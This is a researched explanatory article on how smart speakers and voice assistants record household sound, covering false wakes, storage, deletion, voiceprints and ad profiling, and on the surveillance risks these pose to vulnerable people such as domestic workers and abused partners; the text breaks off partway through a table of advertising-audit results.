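# Surveillance of vulnerable people through voice assistants and smart speakers, and how to weigh it against the devices' benefits

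## What smart speakers are and who is vulnerable to them

A smart speaker is a networked loudspeaker with microphones that runs a voice assistant, software such as Alexa, Siri or Google Assistant that answers spoken requests. People mostly use voice assistants to play music, look things up and control other devices in the home, according to *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (Seymour, Zhan and colleagues, 2023). The microphones stay on because the device has to detect its wake word, the word or phrase that makes it start recording and sending audio to the company that runs the assistant. This makes the device useful to someone who cannot see a screen or reach a switch, but it also means that a partner, child or cleaner may live or work within range of a microphone that somebody else installed. How much this can harm them depends heavily on their relationship with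 that person and on their other circumstances.

### From the Echo to Alexa+

Amazon released the first commercial smart speaker, the Echo, in 2014. Google followed with Google Home in 2016 and Apple with the HomePod in 2018. Some models have had screens since 2017.

All three companies are replacing their original assistants with ones that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Hively (2026) reports in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* that Amazon's new assistant, Alexa+, comes free with a Prime subscription. Google began moving homes to Gemini for Home in autumn 2025. Households have been able to decline so far, but Gemini will replace Google Assistant on all of Google's home devices on 2 August 2027, according to Schenck (2026) in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*. Apple has been slower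 to update its home speakers. MacRumors' *Siri AI Still Not Enabled on HomePod Mini 2* (2026) found the new Siri still missing from Apple's latest small speaker in mid-November, and Christoffel (2026) reports in *Apple confirms Siri AI is not coming to the original HomePod mini* that the original model will never get it.

The change matters for privacy because people say more to the new assistants, and the assistants can keep more of it. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes Alexa+ as having memory-like functions that retain details of past exchanges to personalise later ones. Amazon (2026) says that customers talk to Alexa+ two to three times more than they did to the earlier Alexa, and that "hundreds of millions" use it. These are the company's own figures, and the second is not a count of smart speakers, because people can also use Alexa+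 on a tablet, in a phone app or on the web.

The best recent figures on smart speaker ownership are American. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Pew's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026) puts ownership at 35%, about twice the share with an AI-equipped doorbell. Ownership peaks at 41% among people aged 30 to 49 and drops to 24% among those 65 and older, according to Pew's *People in their 30s and 40s* (2026). NPR and Edison Research also estimated 35% in summer 2022, so the American market has probably levelled off, though the two surveys' questions may have differed slightly. Worldwide, TechInsights expects shipments of smart speakers and displays to fall by 6% this year (*Global Smart Speaker Market Decline Continues*, 2026).

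Ownership is a poor measure of who is exposed to surveillance through smart speakers. A nanny may spend her day beside her employer's Echo, and a wife who tells a Pew survey that her home has a speaker may have no access to its account.

### Who can receive the sound

The company that runs the assistant receives the audio that follows the wake word, plus any audio picked up during a false wake, when the device activates though nobody said the wake word. The account holder, the person who registered the device, controls its settings and can usually see a history of requests, including other people's. Anyone else within range is a bystander. Outside developers write apps for voice assistants (Amazon calls these skills) and receive the requests people make to those apps.

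Police can ask the company for the data it has stored. Seymour and colleagues mention a murder trial for which police tried to obtain Alexa recordings, after which legal scholars began to look more closely at how weakly the law protects data collected in the home and stored in the cloud. Immigration or intelligence agencies could want the same records. Earlier research cited by He and colleagues found that migrant domestic workers in Britain worried more about government surveillance and online harassment than about monitoring by their employers. Their concern is evidence of how they live, but it does not show that any agency has used a smart speaker against them.

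Companies and account holders get household sound because the product works that way, while police have sought it in particular cases. Other state agencies could technically get access to it, and the workers' fears concern government surveillance in general.

### Surveillance as care and as control

The sociologist David Lyon (2022), in *Surveillance*, defines surveillance as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" for the purpose of influencing, managing, protecting or directing people. Because it refers to "attention", the definition covers listening as well as watching. San Francisco newspapers were already objecting in the 1890s to telephone operators who eavesdropped on calls.

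Lyon lists protection among the purposes of surveillance, and he treats surveillance as something that can serve care as well as control. In this sense, a daughter who checks every morning that her father has spoken to his speaker is carrying out surveillance, and so is a husband who reads through his wife's requests every night. The two may use the same app and the same kind of record, but they differ in purpose and in whether the person being watched could tell them to stop, which is why Lyon links surveillance so closely with power and resistance. The purposes can also shift. A daughter who began by checking that her father was up may end by objecting to how late he goes to bed. Privacy researchers call this function creep, the use of a system or its data for something other than its original purpose.

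Some cases fit the definition less clearly. A single accidental recording that nobody plays back is hardly systematic or routine. But Lyon also allows that data collection can make people visible without any operator deliberately paying attention to them. A voice history that grows every day does this, and it could be used to watch a household even if nobody planned to.

### Vulnerability as a situation

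The 18 domestic workers in Britain whom He and colleagues interviewed used smart devices in their own homes and also worked around their employers' devices. Such a worker may be the account holder in her own flat, but at work she is a bystander with little say over what her employer installs. Her control over the devices depends on her situation. Sannon and Forte (2022) make the general point in *Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups*, describing marginalisation as a social process of exclusion that varies with time and place, and not simply a feature of a person.

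"Vulnerable" here means more likely to be watched, or more badly harmed by being watched, because of one's situation. A person can be vulnerable in one of these ways and not the other. For example, two people might be equally likely to have their health information leaked, but the leak might only embarrass one of them, while the other, who lives with HIV, might lose a relationship or a job.

*SoK*, by Warford, Matthews and colleagues, is the most useful overview of such situations. It reviews 95 papers on people at heightened digital risk, compares 31 groups, from teenagers in foster care to journalists, and identifies ten risk factors that recur across them. The researchers came from the University of Maryland and Google, which makes smart speakers.

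| Kind of factor | Risk factor | Example from the studies |
|---|---|---|
| Society | Legal or political situation | Undocumented immigrants in the US worry that the government monitors their social media |
| Society | Marginalisation | Attackers threaten to reveal that someone is transgender |
| Society | Social norms | Families in South Asia expect women to share devices or accounts |
| Relationships | Relationship with the attacker | An abusive partner has access to the victim's devices |
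| Relationships | Reliance on a third party | Older adults with cognitive impairments need carers' help with digital tasks |
| Relationships | Access to other people at risk | An abuser targets children in order to reach the parent who left |
| Personal circumstances | Prominence | National political campaigns face more focused attacks than local ones |
| Personal circumstances | Lack of money or time | People on low incomes rely on old devices that no longer get security updates |
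| Personal circumstances | Accessibility needs that technology serves badly | Refugees still learning English struggle to tell scam calls from genuine ones |
| Personal circumstances | Access to a sensitive resource | Hospital emergency staff can open patients' records |

The framework covers digital safety in general, so applying it to smart speakers requires some extrapolation. For example, a woman's partner may have bought the speaker, hold its account and pay the rent. He needs no technical skill to open the history, and he knows her habits well enough to interpret it. If she has little money of her own, she will also find it harder to leave him or replace the device. Warford and colleagues report that abuse survivors on low incomes had particular trouble protecting their own and their children's digital lives.

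A live-in nanny from abroad may depend on her employer for both wages and housing. He et al. also list language barriers, poor access to information about rights, and fear of retaliation among the pressures on migrant workers in her position. Even if she can see the speaker in the kitchen, she may not dare to ask her employer to unplug it.

A person with dementia may forget that a smart speaker records them. The studies that Warford and colleagues reviewed mostly describe milder impairment, but risk factors still compounded one another. People shared their passwords with carers because they forgot them, which gave the carers access to everything the passwords protected. Some had trouble remembering whether they had made a purchase, so they could not easily tell fraud from a lapse of memory.

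Such situations are common. In *Who is At-Risk?*, Heung, Weizenegger and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,001 US adults about ten contextual risk factors. Nearly half described themselves as short of resources, and those who did had a higher chance of experiencing four common attacks. The survey covered problems such as scams, harassment and hacked accounts, which are quite different from surveillance through a speaker, but its results make it hard to treat vulnerable users as a small minority for whom a company can design later.

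Research on voice assistants themselves has been slow to study many of these people. Of the 117 papers that Seymour and colleagues reviewed, 22 focused on the experience of a particular group: 13 looked at age, 7 at disability, one at trans and non-binary people, and one at Portuguese speakers. None of the 22 focused on migrant workers or abused partners. Of the papers with human participants, 94% drew them wholly or mostly from North America and Europe. The review stopped in 2021 and later work has filled some of the gap, but much of what researchers know about the most exposed people still comes from studies of smart homes in general, including cameras.

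### What makes a flow of information wrong

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a way to decide whether it would wrong anyone if a particular recipient got a recording. Under this theory, a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. Describing a flow means naming its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the conditions of transmission, such as confidence, consent or a court order.

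Suppose a woman asks the speaker in her kitchen to remind her about a clinic appointment on Thursday. She is both the sender and the subject of the information, which is medical. The recipient is the company, and the condition is that it uses her words to set the reminder. Most people would probably accept that, as they accept telling a receptionist. If her partner then reads the request in the account's history, the recipient has changed, and unless she wanted him to know, this breaks the confidentiality people expect around medical visits. If the company uses the appointment to choose advertisements for her, the recipient is the same but the condition has changed. If a carer asks for the reminder on her behalf, the carer is the sender and the woman is still the subject, but she may not know that the company has the information.

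This is much more precise than asking whether the recording is "private", and it explains why agreeing to one use of a recording does not mean agreeing to another. Seymour and colleagues cite Nissenbaum for a similar reason when they criticise privacy labels that reduce people's varied concerns to a single score for the device.

Nissenbaum's theory depends on norms, however, and people have had little time to work out norms for smart speakers, such as what a guest should expect in a friend's living room. Some older norms are also part of the problem. Where a family expects a wife to share her devices, a husband who reads the history on them is following custom. Nissenbaum replies that a custom must itself be judged by whether the flow of information serves the interests of the people involved and the purposes of the setting. This keeps the theory from endorsing whatever people happen to do,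 but it makes the judgment depend largely on what a home is for, and the husband and wife may disagree about that.

### The utility-surveillance trade-off

The features that make a smart speaker useful often also make it better at monitoring people. Researchers can mean two different things by this trade-off.

A smart speaker that can pick up a request from someone lying on the floor across the room can also pick up a visitor in the armchair. Analysing speech on the device instead of on the company's servers reduces what the company receives, but it needs hardware that a cheap speaker may lack. The HomePod mini 2 has 2 GB of memory and Siri AI needs at least 8 GB, so requests that draw on personal information will have to go through a paired iPhone or iPad, according to MacRumors.

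Some apparent limits are choices about which functions to bundle. Amazon sells an Echo Studio with a camera for $30 more than the standard model. The camera lets Alexa explain the rules of a board game someone holds up to it, and it also lets a customer look into the room from the Alexa app while away. A designer could offer the board game help without the remote viewing.

The other meaning concerns who gains and who bears the risk. The person who checks the room from the app gets reassurance, while the cleaner in the room is watched. Discussing earlier research on cameras, He and colleagues describe an asymmetry between "those who benefit from the device and those who are merely exposed". Subtracting risks from benefits for the whole household would hide this asymmetry, because a large gain to the account holder can outweigh a serious loss to somebody who never agreed to the exchange. Better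 engineering does not necessarily help either. Even if a company moved all its speech recognition onto the speaker and received nothing from the kitchen, the woman's partner could still open the history and read about the clinic.

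## How sound in the home becomes a stored recording

The woman's partner can read about the clinic in the account's history only after the speaker detects its wake word and sends her request to the company, which turns it into text and stores it. Most household sound doesn't trigger the speaker, so it isn't sent. But the speaker sometimes mistakes other sound for its wake word, and these false wakes put speech that nobody meant for the device into the same history as her reminder.

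*Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, 2020) describes in unusual detail what happens inside a speaker. The researchers took control of a first-generation Amazon Echo and decrypted its traffic with Amazon's servers. The Echo ran software from October 2019, so their exact numbers are out of date, but Amazon's current documentation describes the same basic sequence.

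### Detecting the wake word

A smart speaker keeps the last moments of sound in a buffer, a small memory that new audio constantly overwrites. It needs the buffer because the detector can recognise "Alexa" only after somebody has said it. The audio the speaker sends therefore starts slightly before the wake word. Schönherr and colleagues measured about half a second of this earlier sound. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* gives "a fraction of a second", though the company's help pages in 2014 mentioned "a few seconds". If the woman was talking to her sister just before she addressed the speaker, the last word or two of their conversation may be sent with her request.

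The detector is a small speech-recognition model that runs on the speaker itself. On the Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined, the model for the wake word "Computer" took up less than 2 megabytes, and detection used about half of the processor's time. The model gave each sound a score between 0 and 1 for how closely it matched the wake word. The Echo woke if the score was above 0.57. A score between 0.1 and 0.57 counted as a near miss, so no light came on and no audio left the device. The threshold for waking dropped to 0.43 while the Echo was playing music or handling a call.

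Suppose someone calls "Alexa" across the kitchen while a song is playing, and the noise lowers the score to 0.5. At the usual threshold, she would have to repeat herself. At the lower one, the Echo wakes, but it would also wake if a guest said "a lesson" and that scored 0.5 too. That phrase set off Alexa in the researchers' tests. For any given detector, lowering the threshold to catch more real wake words also causes more false wakes from similar sounds. People with faint voices benefit most from a low threshold, but the extra false wakes affect everyone within range.

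A better detector can reduce both kinds of error because it separates the scores of real wake words more clearly from those of sounds mistaken for them. Amazon says the chip in its 2025 Echo Dot Max improves wake-word detection "by over 50%", but does not specify whether this means fewer missed requests or fewer false wakes.

### What the speaker sends

Once a score passes the threshold, the speaker's light comes on and it starts streaming audio to the company. Amazon's servers check for the wake word again with a larger model, a step the company introduced in May 2017. If the larger model finds no wake word, the servers signal the speaker to stop streaming. Schönherr and colleagues found that this took a second or two, but by then the speaker had already uploaded the half second from the buffer and the sound it had mistaken for its wake word.

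When the larger model makes the same mistake, the device can go on to send ten seconds or more of conversation. This happened with about half of the false wakes in the tests, though the share varied between assistants. Microsoft's servers caught all but 8 of the 197 false wakes by its assistant, Cortana. The second check can shorten a false wake, but it cannot keep the sound in the house, because the company has to receive the audio to check it.

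If the servers find the wake word, they transcribe the request, work out an answer and send it back to the speaker as an audio file, no matter whose voice it was. Some assistants can tell members of a household apart by their voices, but Schönherr and colleagues note that this does not restrict who can wake the speaker, since makers expect guests to use it.

To avoid waking for advertisements, the Echo also compared incoming sound with 50 stored audio fingerprints, mostly of current advertisements for Amazon products. It regularly reported any matches to Amazon. Schönherr and colleagues worried that the company could use these reports to work out what a household watches. They documented the reports but did not show that Amazon used them this way.

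### False wakes in the laboratory

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, ran the first large repeatable test of false wakes, at Northeastern University in the US and Imperial College London. They played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television shows, just over a million words, to seven speakers running Alexa, Google Assistant, Siri or Cortana. The shows included hundreds of different voices, and their subtitles showed what an actor had said just before a speaker woke. The speakers sat in an insulated cabinet, and the shows played at about the volume of a casual conversation. The researchers played all the shows twice in each country between November 2019 and January 2020, totaling 536 hours. They filmed the speakers' lights to detect wakes, and also checked network traffic and the activation histories that Amazon and Google provide.

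Dubois and colleagues' headline result of up to 0.95 false wakes an hour came from the worst combination of speaker and show, an Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" during *Riverdale*. The worst speaker over all 12 shows in the American test was a Harman Kardon Invoke running Cortana, with 54 different false wakes, or about 0.4 for each hour of dialogue. Newspapers and websites, including TechRadar in *Your smart speaker could be listening in on your conversations by accident*, repeated a figure of up to 19 false wakes a day. That figure came from preliminary findings, which the researchers replaced in July 2020 after improving their analysis.

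Most false wakes lasted a few seconds, but a tenth of the HomePod's lasted 10 seconds or more, long enough for someone to mention a diagnosis or a debt. When the researchers replayed the same scenes, the typical false wake occurred in less than a quarter of the runs, so it is hard for a household to learn which words to avoid.

Schönherr and colleagues, working in Germany, tested 11 smart speakers from eight makers, including three Chinese models and a German one. They attached a light sensor to each device, placed the devices about a metre from a loudspeaker in a soundproof chamber, and played 24-hour samples of television, news, read speech and recorded dinner parties. They played every sample twice and replayed each suspected false wake ten times. Two reviewers then excluded any case in which someone had said the wake word or a similar word, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa".

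| Wake word | False wakes in 288 hours of television, news and read speech | Average per 24 hours | False wakes in 24 hours of dinner parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 197 | 16.4 | 1 |
| Alexa | 99 | 8.3 | 1 |
| Computer | 77 | 6.4 | 3 |
| Amazon | 57 | 4.8 | 10 |
| Echo | 43 | 3.6 | 0 |
| OK Google or Hey Google | 16 | 1.3 | 7 |
| Hey Siri | 8 | 0.7 | 1 |

The dinner parties, recorded in 20 real homes, are the closest of these samples to ordinary household talk. "Alexa" had far fewer false triggers with them than with television, and Schönherr and colleagues attribute the lower numbers to the recordings containing fewer words. But "Amazon" and Google's wake words had more false triggers, so the television results do not simply exaggerate what happens in a home.

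The two studies disagree about Apple's HomePod, which was among the worst speakers for Dubois and colleagues, with 51 false wakes, and the best for Schönherr and colleagues. Their counting rules probably explain part of the difference. Dubois and colleagues counted a false wake when an actor woke a HomePod by saying "Siri" without "Hey", while Schönherr and colleagues excluded words closely related to a wake word. Apple may also have changed its software between the tests.

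Language also affected the results. "Am Sonntag", German for "on Sunday", tended to set off "Amazon", and the Mandarin word for big brother, *dàgē*, often woke an Echo. Schönherr and colleagues found no notable difference between men's and women's voices. Dubois and colleagues noticed many false wakes during Spanish dialogue in the crime series *Narcos* and during mumbled or heavily accented speech. They suggested that people who do not speak English clearly may face an additional risk, but too few false wakes repeated to confirm this. If they are right, a nanny who phones her family in her own language near her employer's speaker would be more exposed than the employer.

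### One in a million and one in a hundred

More recent figures come from *Garner v. Amazon*, a lawsuit brought by people who live with Alexa devices. In the *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, signed 31 March 2026), Judge Robert Lasnik writes that an Alexa device decides about 2.4 million times a month whether to wake, and that about one in a million of those decisions is a false wake. He also writes that Amazon knew that false wakes made up about one in every hundred recordings.

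The two rates are consistent because they divide the same false wakes by different totals, the first by all the detector's decisions and the second by the device's recordings. A device that makes 2.4 million decisions a month and wakes falsely on one in a million will have about 2.4 false wakes a month. If those are 1% of its recordings, it makes about 240 recordings a month, or eight a day, and the other 237 or so are requests that somebody meant to make. The first rate is so low because the detector makes almost one decision a second, day and night, even when the room is silent or empty.

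The figure of 240 is an inference from rounded averages and does not appear in the order, but the 2.4 false wakes fit the plaintiffs' evidence of one to three per device a month. The rate will vary a great deal between homes. Lasnik remarks that a household could expect false wakes every day if someone in it is called Alexa or drives a Lexus. Amazon described false wakes internally as "exceedingly rare" but declined to call them "very rare" in public, because most people will eventually experience one.

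Even a false-wake rate of one in a hundred recordings can be misleading for a bystander, because it is an average over recordings that mostly come from people who chose to talk to the device. If a cleaner never talks to her employer's smart speaker, every recording of her own conversation comes from a false wake.

The court's figures are far lower than the laboratory ones. In Schönherr and colleagues' tests, Alexa woke falsely about eight times in a day of broadcast or read speech, while the court's order implies about one false wake every 12 days. Much of this gap is expected because the researchers played speech at close range around the clock, and few homes are that noisy. Detectors may also have improved since 2020. The researchers counted every false wake that turned on the light, including those that the servers quickly rejected, while Lasnik does not specify whether his figures include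 these. Alexa also woke falsely once in 24 hours of dinner parties. That is closer to the court's rate, because a household might take a week or two to produce that much conversation near its speaker, but one event is too few to calculate a rate from.

### Whether the devices record everything

The smart speakers that Schönherr and colleagues tested analysed sound continuously but sent very little of it to the companies. The researchers could decrypt the traffic of one Echo, and they confirmed that it sent microphone audio to Amazon only while its light was on. They could not read the other speakers' traffic, but its volume and timing suggested the same behaviour, except in Xiaomi's speaker, which seemed to upload sounds that nearly matched its wake word without turning on its light.

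Dubois and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing video of the speakers' lights with the companies' logs. The two matched for at least 96% of false wakes on the Amazon and Google speakers. In four cases the camera recorded a light but the log had no matching entry, and in three of those the network traffic looked like an audio upload. The researchers considered such cases too rare to suggest secret recording, and they found no hidden wake words. The missing entries do show that an account's history can be slightly incomplete.

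These tests cannot rule out faults. Dubois and colleagues mention an earlier one that made the Google Home Mini send audio to Google continuously. The tests also predate Alexa+, which relies less on the wake word. When a customer joins Alexa+, Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode, which lets people make another request without repeating the wake word. A light shows when the microphone is open for this, but a person who walks into the kitchen during somebody else's exchange with Alexa could be recorded without a false wake. The account holder can also set the speaker to play a tone whenever it sends audio, which would help a bystander who is blind or facing the other way, but on most Echos it is off by default.

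### Storage and human reviewers

Amazon stores a recording and a transcript of each request, and the account holder can play and read them in the Alexa app. The app also shows false wakes. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* presents this history as a way for customers to see what Alexa records and doesn't record. According to Schönherr and colleagues, Apple in 2020 let users delete their Siri recordings but not listen to them. This protected users from others in the household, but they also couldn't check what Apple had.

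In summer 2019, news organisations reported that people working for the companies were listening to recordings to transcribe and label them. Dubois and colleagues add that several companies had contracted this work out, and that some of the recordings contained private and intimate moments. The companies wanted human reviewers because speech recognition improves when somebody corrects its mistakes. In Amazon's example, a reviewer notices that Alexa mistook a question about the weather in Austin for one about Boston.

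Many companies paused their human review programmes after the public outcry. Amazon considered excluding all customers from human review by default but instead required them to opt out, because it regarded the practice as "critically important to making Alexa better", according to a GeekWire report summarised by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The company still says that people review "an extremely small sample" of interactions. It gives no number, and with hundreds of millions of users, even a tiny share could be a lot of recordings. Amazon did produce undisputed evidence in *Garner* that no human had reviewed any of the false wakes from the plaintiffs' accounts.

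### What deletion removes

When US senator Chris Coons asked Amazon in 2019 how long it kept people's recordings, its vice-president Brian Huseman answered that it kept both recordings and transcripts until the customer deleted them (TechRadar, *Amazon Alexa stores voice recordings for as long as it likes*). Amazon also confirmed that it kept some data from voice interactions even after users had deleted the audio (Silicon Republic, *Amazon keeps some of your Alexa data indefinitely*, 2019). In September 2019, it announced an automatic deletion feature (Fortune, 2019).

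Account holders can now have Amazon delete recordings and transcripts after 3 or 18 months. The period runs from the last request in a "chat", a group of requests that Alexa treats as related, so returning to an old subject can keep earlier requests in storage for longer. The strictest option is to save no recordings. Amazon then deletes the audio once it has processed the request, but according to *Delete Alexa Voice Recordings and Transcripts Automatically*, it keeps the transcript until the chat has been inactive for 30 days. Unless somebody deletes the transcript by hand, the woman's partner could still read about the clinic during that time.

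If a user chooses not to save recordings, Amazon deletes the account's voice IDs (the voiceprints that let Alexa tell speakers apart), and the features that depend on them stop working.

Deleting a chat removes its recordings and transcripts from Amazon's servers, but other records of the exchange may remain. Amazon has to keep a reminder for it to go off, and it can also keep orders, records of product searches, and preferences that Alexa has learned. Outside developers may keep the text of requests made to their skills, although Amazon does not give them the recordings. Copies that no longer identify the customer may also remain, as may any models that Amazon has already trained on the data.

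In *Garner*, the plaintiffs argued that Amazon had trouble fulfilling requests to delete audio, and that it kept transcripts after customers had asked it to delete the recordings they came from. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington did not decide in its order whether either accusation was true. For the purposes of the motion, Judge Lasnik assumed that Amazon had failed to honour its promise to delete audio, and that the promise was misleading to the extent that transcripts survived. He did not need to decide the facts because none of the plaintiffs claimed to have tried to delete anything, so none could show harm from a failed deletion.

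He also assumed that Amazon's statements about keeping, reviewing and using false wakes had misled people for part of the period. But he found that the company had clearly disclosed that it retained Alexa data and used it to improve its services, and that its help pages had covered the retention of false wakes since at least 2019. The order therefore supports the conclusion that Amazon kept false wakes in the same way as other recordings, but not the much more serious conclusion that it kept audio customers had told it to delete.

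### The end of local audio processing on the Echo

Until 28 March 2025, some customers could use a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the Echo process their audio itself instead of sending it to Amazon. Amazon withdrew the setting because it was adding generative AI features "that rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud", according to an email to customers quoted by Gizmodo. It moved everyone who had used the setting to "Don't save recordings". Their audio now goes to Amazon, which says it deletes the recordings after processing them.

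The change affected few people directly. The setting worked on only three Echo models, in the US, with the device set to English, and Amazon told reporters that under 0.03% of customers used it, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Such low use is weak evidence that people did not want the setting, because most Echo owners could not turn it on.

The old setting also protected less than its name might suggest. TWiT's *Amazon Quietly Ending Voice Recording Privacy Feature on Select Echo Devices*, a summary of comments by the technology reviewer Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, explains that the Echo still sent Amazon a text transcript of each command. Amazon would have learned about the clinic even with the setting on. The setting kept only the sound itself at home, including the speaker's accent and tone and anybody talking in the background. Customers who lost the setting now depend on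 Amazon to delete audio that the company previously never received.

### What Alexa+ and the new Echo Studio add

With Alexa+, Amazon stores more than spoken requests. Customers can give the assistant notes and documents to store, and Amazon says that Alexa also draws on their calendars, emails, linked accounts and past conversations. If someone mentions that she likes Thai food, Alexa may use that the next time she asks for a restaurant. Amazon may keep this preference even after she deletes the conversation, because its deletion policy allows it to keep what it needs to personalise the service. It could also keep something she said in a deleted chat about her clinic.

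Alexa+ can also pass information between services. In Amazon's example, a customer asks a music skill for a holiday playlist, and Alexa may send the skill's developer information about her earlier conversations on snorkelling gear and beaches. With the older Alexa, people could turn on a feature to delete their history by voice, for instance by saying "delete everything I said today". This does not work with Alexa+, according to Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History*, so they have to use the app or the privacy settings on Amazon's website. A guest who wants something she said deleted will probably have to ask the account holder to do it.

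Some smart speakers can now send images as well as sound. Amazon's Echo Studio with Home Camera went on sale on 28 October 2026 for $249.99 (Popa, 2026, *Amazon puts a camera in Echo Studio so Alexa can see*). The camera is the only hardware difference from the 2025 model, which Amazon still sells (Kerns, 2026, *Amazon's new Echo Studio speaker is also a home surveillance camera*). A visitor who knows the Echo Studio as a speaker may therefore not think to look for a camera.

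A button turns off both the microphones and the camera, and an indicator shows when images are going to Amazon's servers. A cleaner who notices the indicator will know that the camera is streaming, but not whether her employer is watching through the app.

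## What recordings reveal and how companies use them for profiling

When the woman in the kitchen asks for her clinic reminder, her words reveal that she is seeing a doctor on Thursday. The sound of her voice may also suggest her rough age, where she grew up and whether she has a cold. The times of her requests, recorded over months, show when she is usually at home. There is much better evidence that companies build advertising profiles from what people ask for than from how they sound.

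*Privacy across the boundary* (2026) compared the stated practices of leading voice assistants in September 2024. Nine in ten reported collecting a broad range of data, including location, device usage and voice recordings, and half reported sharing everything they collected with third-party services. These descriptions come from the companies and contain little information about what anyone infers from the data.

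### What people ask for, and when

The words in a recording need the least analysis. If someone asks for Islamic prayer times or the nearest HIV clinic, anyone who reads the transcript can guess at their religion or health. The company may not even need the transcript. *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues, 2023) points out that knowing a customer opened a particular health skill can be enough. These guesses are most likely to be wrong about who was speaking and why. A teenager may ask about dementia for a school project, and a guest who asks for the rosary leaves that request in the host's history.

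A long record also shows habits. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) analysed nine months of logs from an Italian-speaking adult with Down syndrome who used an Echo Pop. The logs showed how often the person used Alexa, which kinds of request recurred and when Alexa misunderstood. The researchers wanted to know how well the assistant suited its user, but someone else could use the same logs to learn the person's daily routine, or take a rise in failed requests as a sign that their speech was getting worse. One person's logs cannot show how often such a guess would be right.

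Shopping records give some idea of how much a pattern of behavior can reveal about a person. *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (2025) showed that simple models could easily infer sensitive attributes of American consumers from their purchases. Smart speaker requests are a different kind of data, though they include some purchases.

### What a voice gives away

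According to Ross et al. (2026), people can quickly judge a stranger's gender, age and race from their voice with reasonable accuracy, and an accent often reveals their first language or where they grew up. Software can use the same cues. Some newer language models take in audio directly, so they receive pitch, intonation and accent along with the words, while an assistant that works only from a transcript loses most of this information.

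Emotion and illness are harder to infer. An emotion may last only a few minutes, and people express it differently. Many illnesses are rare enough that even a good test would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users have an illness, and software correctly classifies 90% of both the sick and the healthy. It would flag 90 sick people and 990 healthy ones, so only one flag in twelve would be correct. A company selling cough drops could tolerate that error rate, but an insurer that acted on the flags would treat many healthy people unfairly.

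Researchers have also repeatedly found that speech recognition is more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. An older report, South China Morning Post's *Amazon's Alexa and Google Home show accent bias*, described smart speakers as working best with voices from the American regions where they were popular, and worst with Chinese and Spanish accents. These findings concern transcription, but errors in a transcript carry over into any profile based on it. Software that infers emotion could have similar problems. If it was trained on steady voices, it might mistake the shaky voice that essential tremor can cause for a sign of fear. A nanny with a strong accent might therefore reveal less to the company than her employer does, but the company could also label her wrongly more often.

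### How a speaker recognises a voice

A voiceprint lets Alexa tell the woman's requests from her partner's. To create one, the system typically records a person saying a few phrases. A neural network then converts the audio into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, which the system stores as the voiceprint. Developers train the network on many speakers so that two clips of the same person produce similar vectors even when the words differ.

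When somebody speaks later, the system makes a new vector and compares it with the stored one. A common similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, *a* and *b*:

$$s(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The score is 1 if the vectors point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. If the score exceeds a set threshold, the system classifies the speaker as the same person.

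As with wake words, changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches (taking one person for another) but more missed matches (failing to recognise a known speaker). If a system were tested on 1,000 pairs of clips from the same person and 1,000 pairs from different people, a threshold of 0.5 might produce 80 false matches and 5 missed matches, while a threshold of 0.7 might produce 20 of each. The system's equal error rate, the rate at the threshold where both errors are equally common, would then be 2%. Researchers use this rate to compare systems, but a company can choose a different threshold. It might accept a weak match before playing someone's favourite songs and require a much stronger one before placing an order.

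A single equal error rate can hide differences between groups. If the network's training data included few children or people with speech impairments, two clips of the same child may get a lower similarity score than two clips of the same adult. A threshold that fails to recognize 2% of speakers overall might fail to recognize 6% of children. The network may also confuse two similar voices, so a woman could hear her sister's calendar read out.

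The risk of a false match also grows with the number of stored voiceprints. If the false match rate is 1% and errors are independent, a visitor has about a 4% chance of matching at least one of four residents, but will almost certainly match somebody in a collection of 1,000. False matches are therefore a much greater problem for police voiceprint databases than for a smart speaker in a family kitchen.

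### The 2022 audit of Alexa and advertising

The audit by Iqbal and colleagues is the best-known test of whether talking to a smart speaker affects the advertisements people get. It first appeared in 2022 as *Your Echos are Heard*, and the researchers published a revised version in October 2023.

They created nine simulated users, or personas, each with a different interest: connected cars, dating, fashion, pets, religion, smart homes, wine and other drinks, health and fitness, or travel. Every persona had its own Amazon account, Echo and internet address. For each persona, the researchers installed the 50 most-reviewed skills in the matching category and had a computer-generated voice speak sample commands. A tenth persona, the control, had an account and an Echo but used no skills.

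The Echos encrypted their traffic, so the researchers could see which companies' servers the devices contacted but not what they sent. The researchers therefore looked for indirect evidence in advertising auctions. When someone opens a web page, advertisers may bid for space on it, and on some sites the bids pass through the visitor's browser, where researchers can record them. Advertisers tend to bid more when they know something about the visitor. If the personas differ only in what they have said to their Echos, higher bids for some of them suggest that somebody in the auction is using that information.

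The researchers visited the same 200 websites with all the personas at once, logged in to each persona's Amazon account. They did this 6 times after installing the skills and 25 times after talking to them. They compared bids only for advertising spaces that had loaded for every persona. Installing the skills made no discernible difference to the bids, but talking to them did.

| Persona | Median bid per 1,000 visitors | Mean bid per 1,000 visitors | Adjusted p-value |
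|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation and trip planners | 0.099 | 0.255 | 0.015 |
| Connected car | 0.099 | 0.267 | 0.026 |
| Dating | 0.099 | 0.198 | 0.030 |
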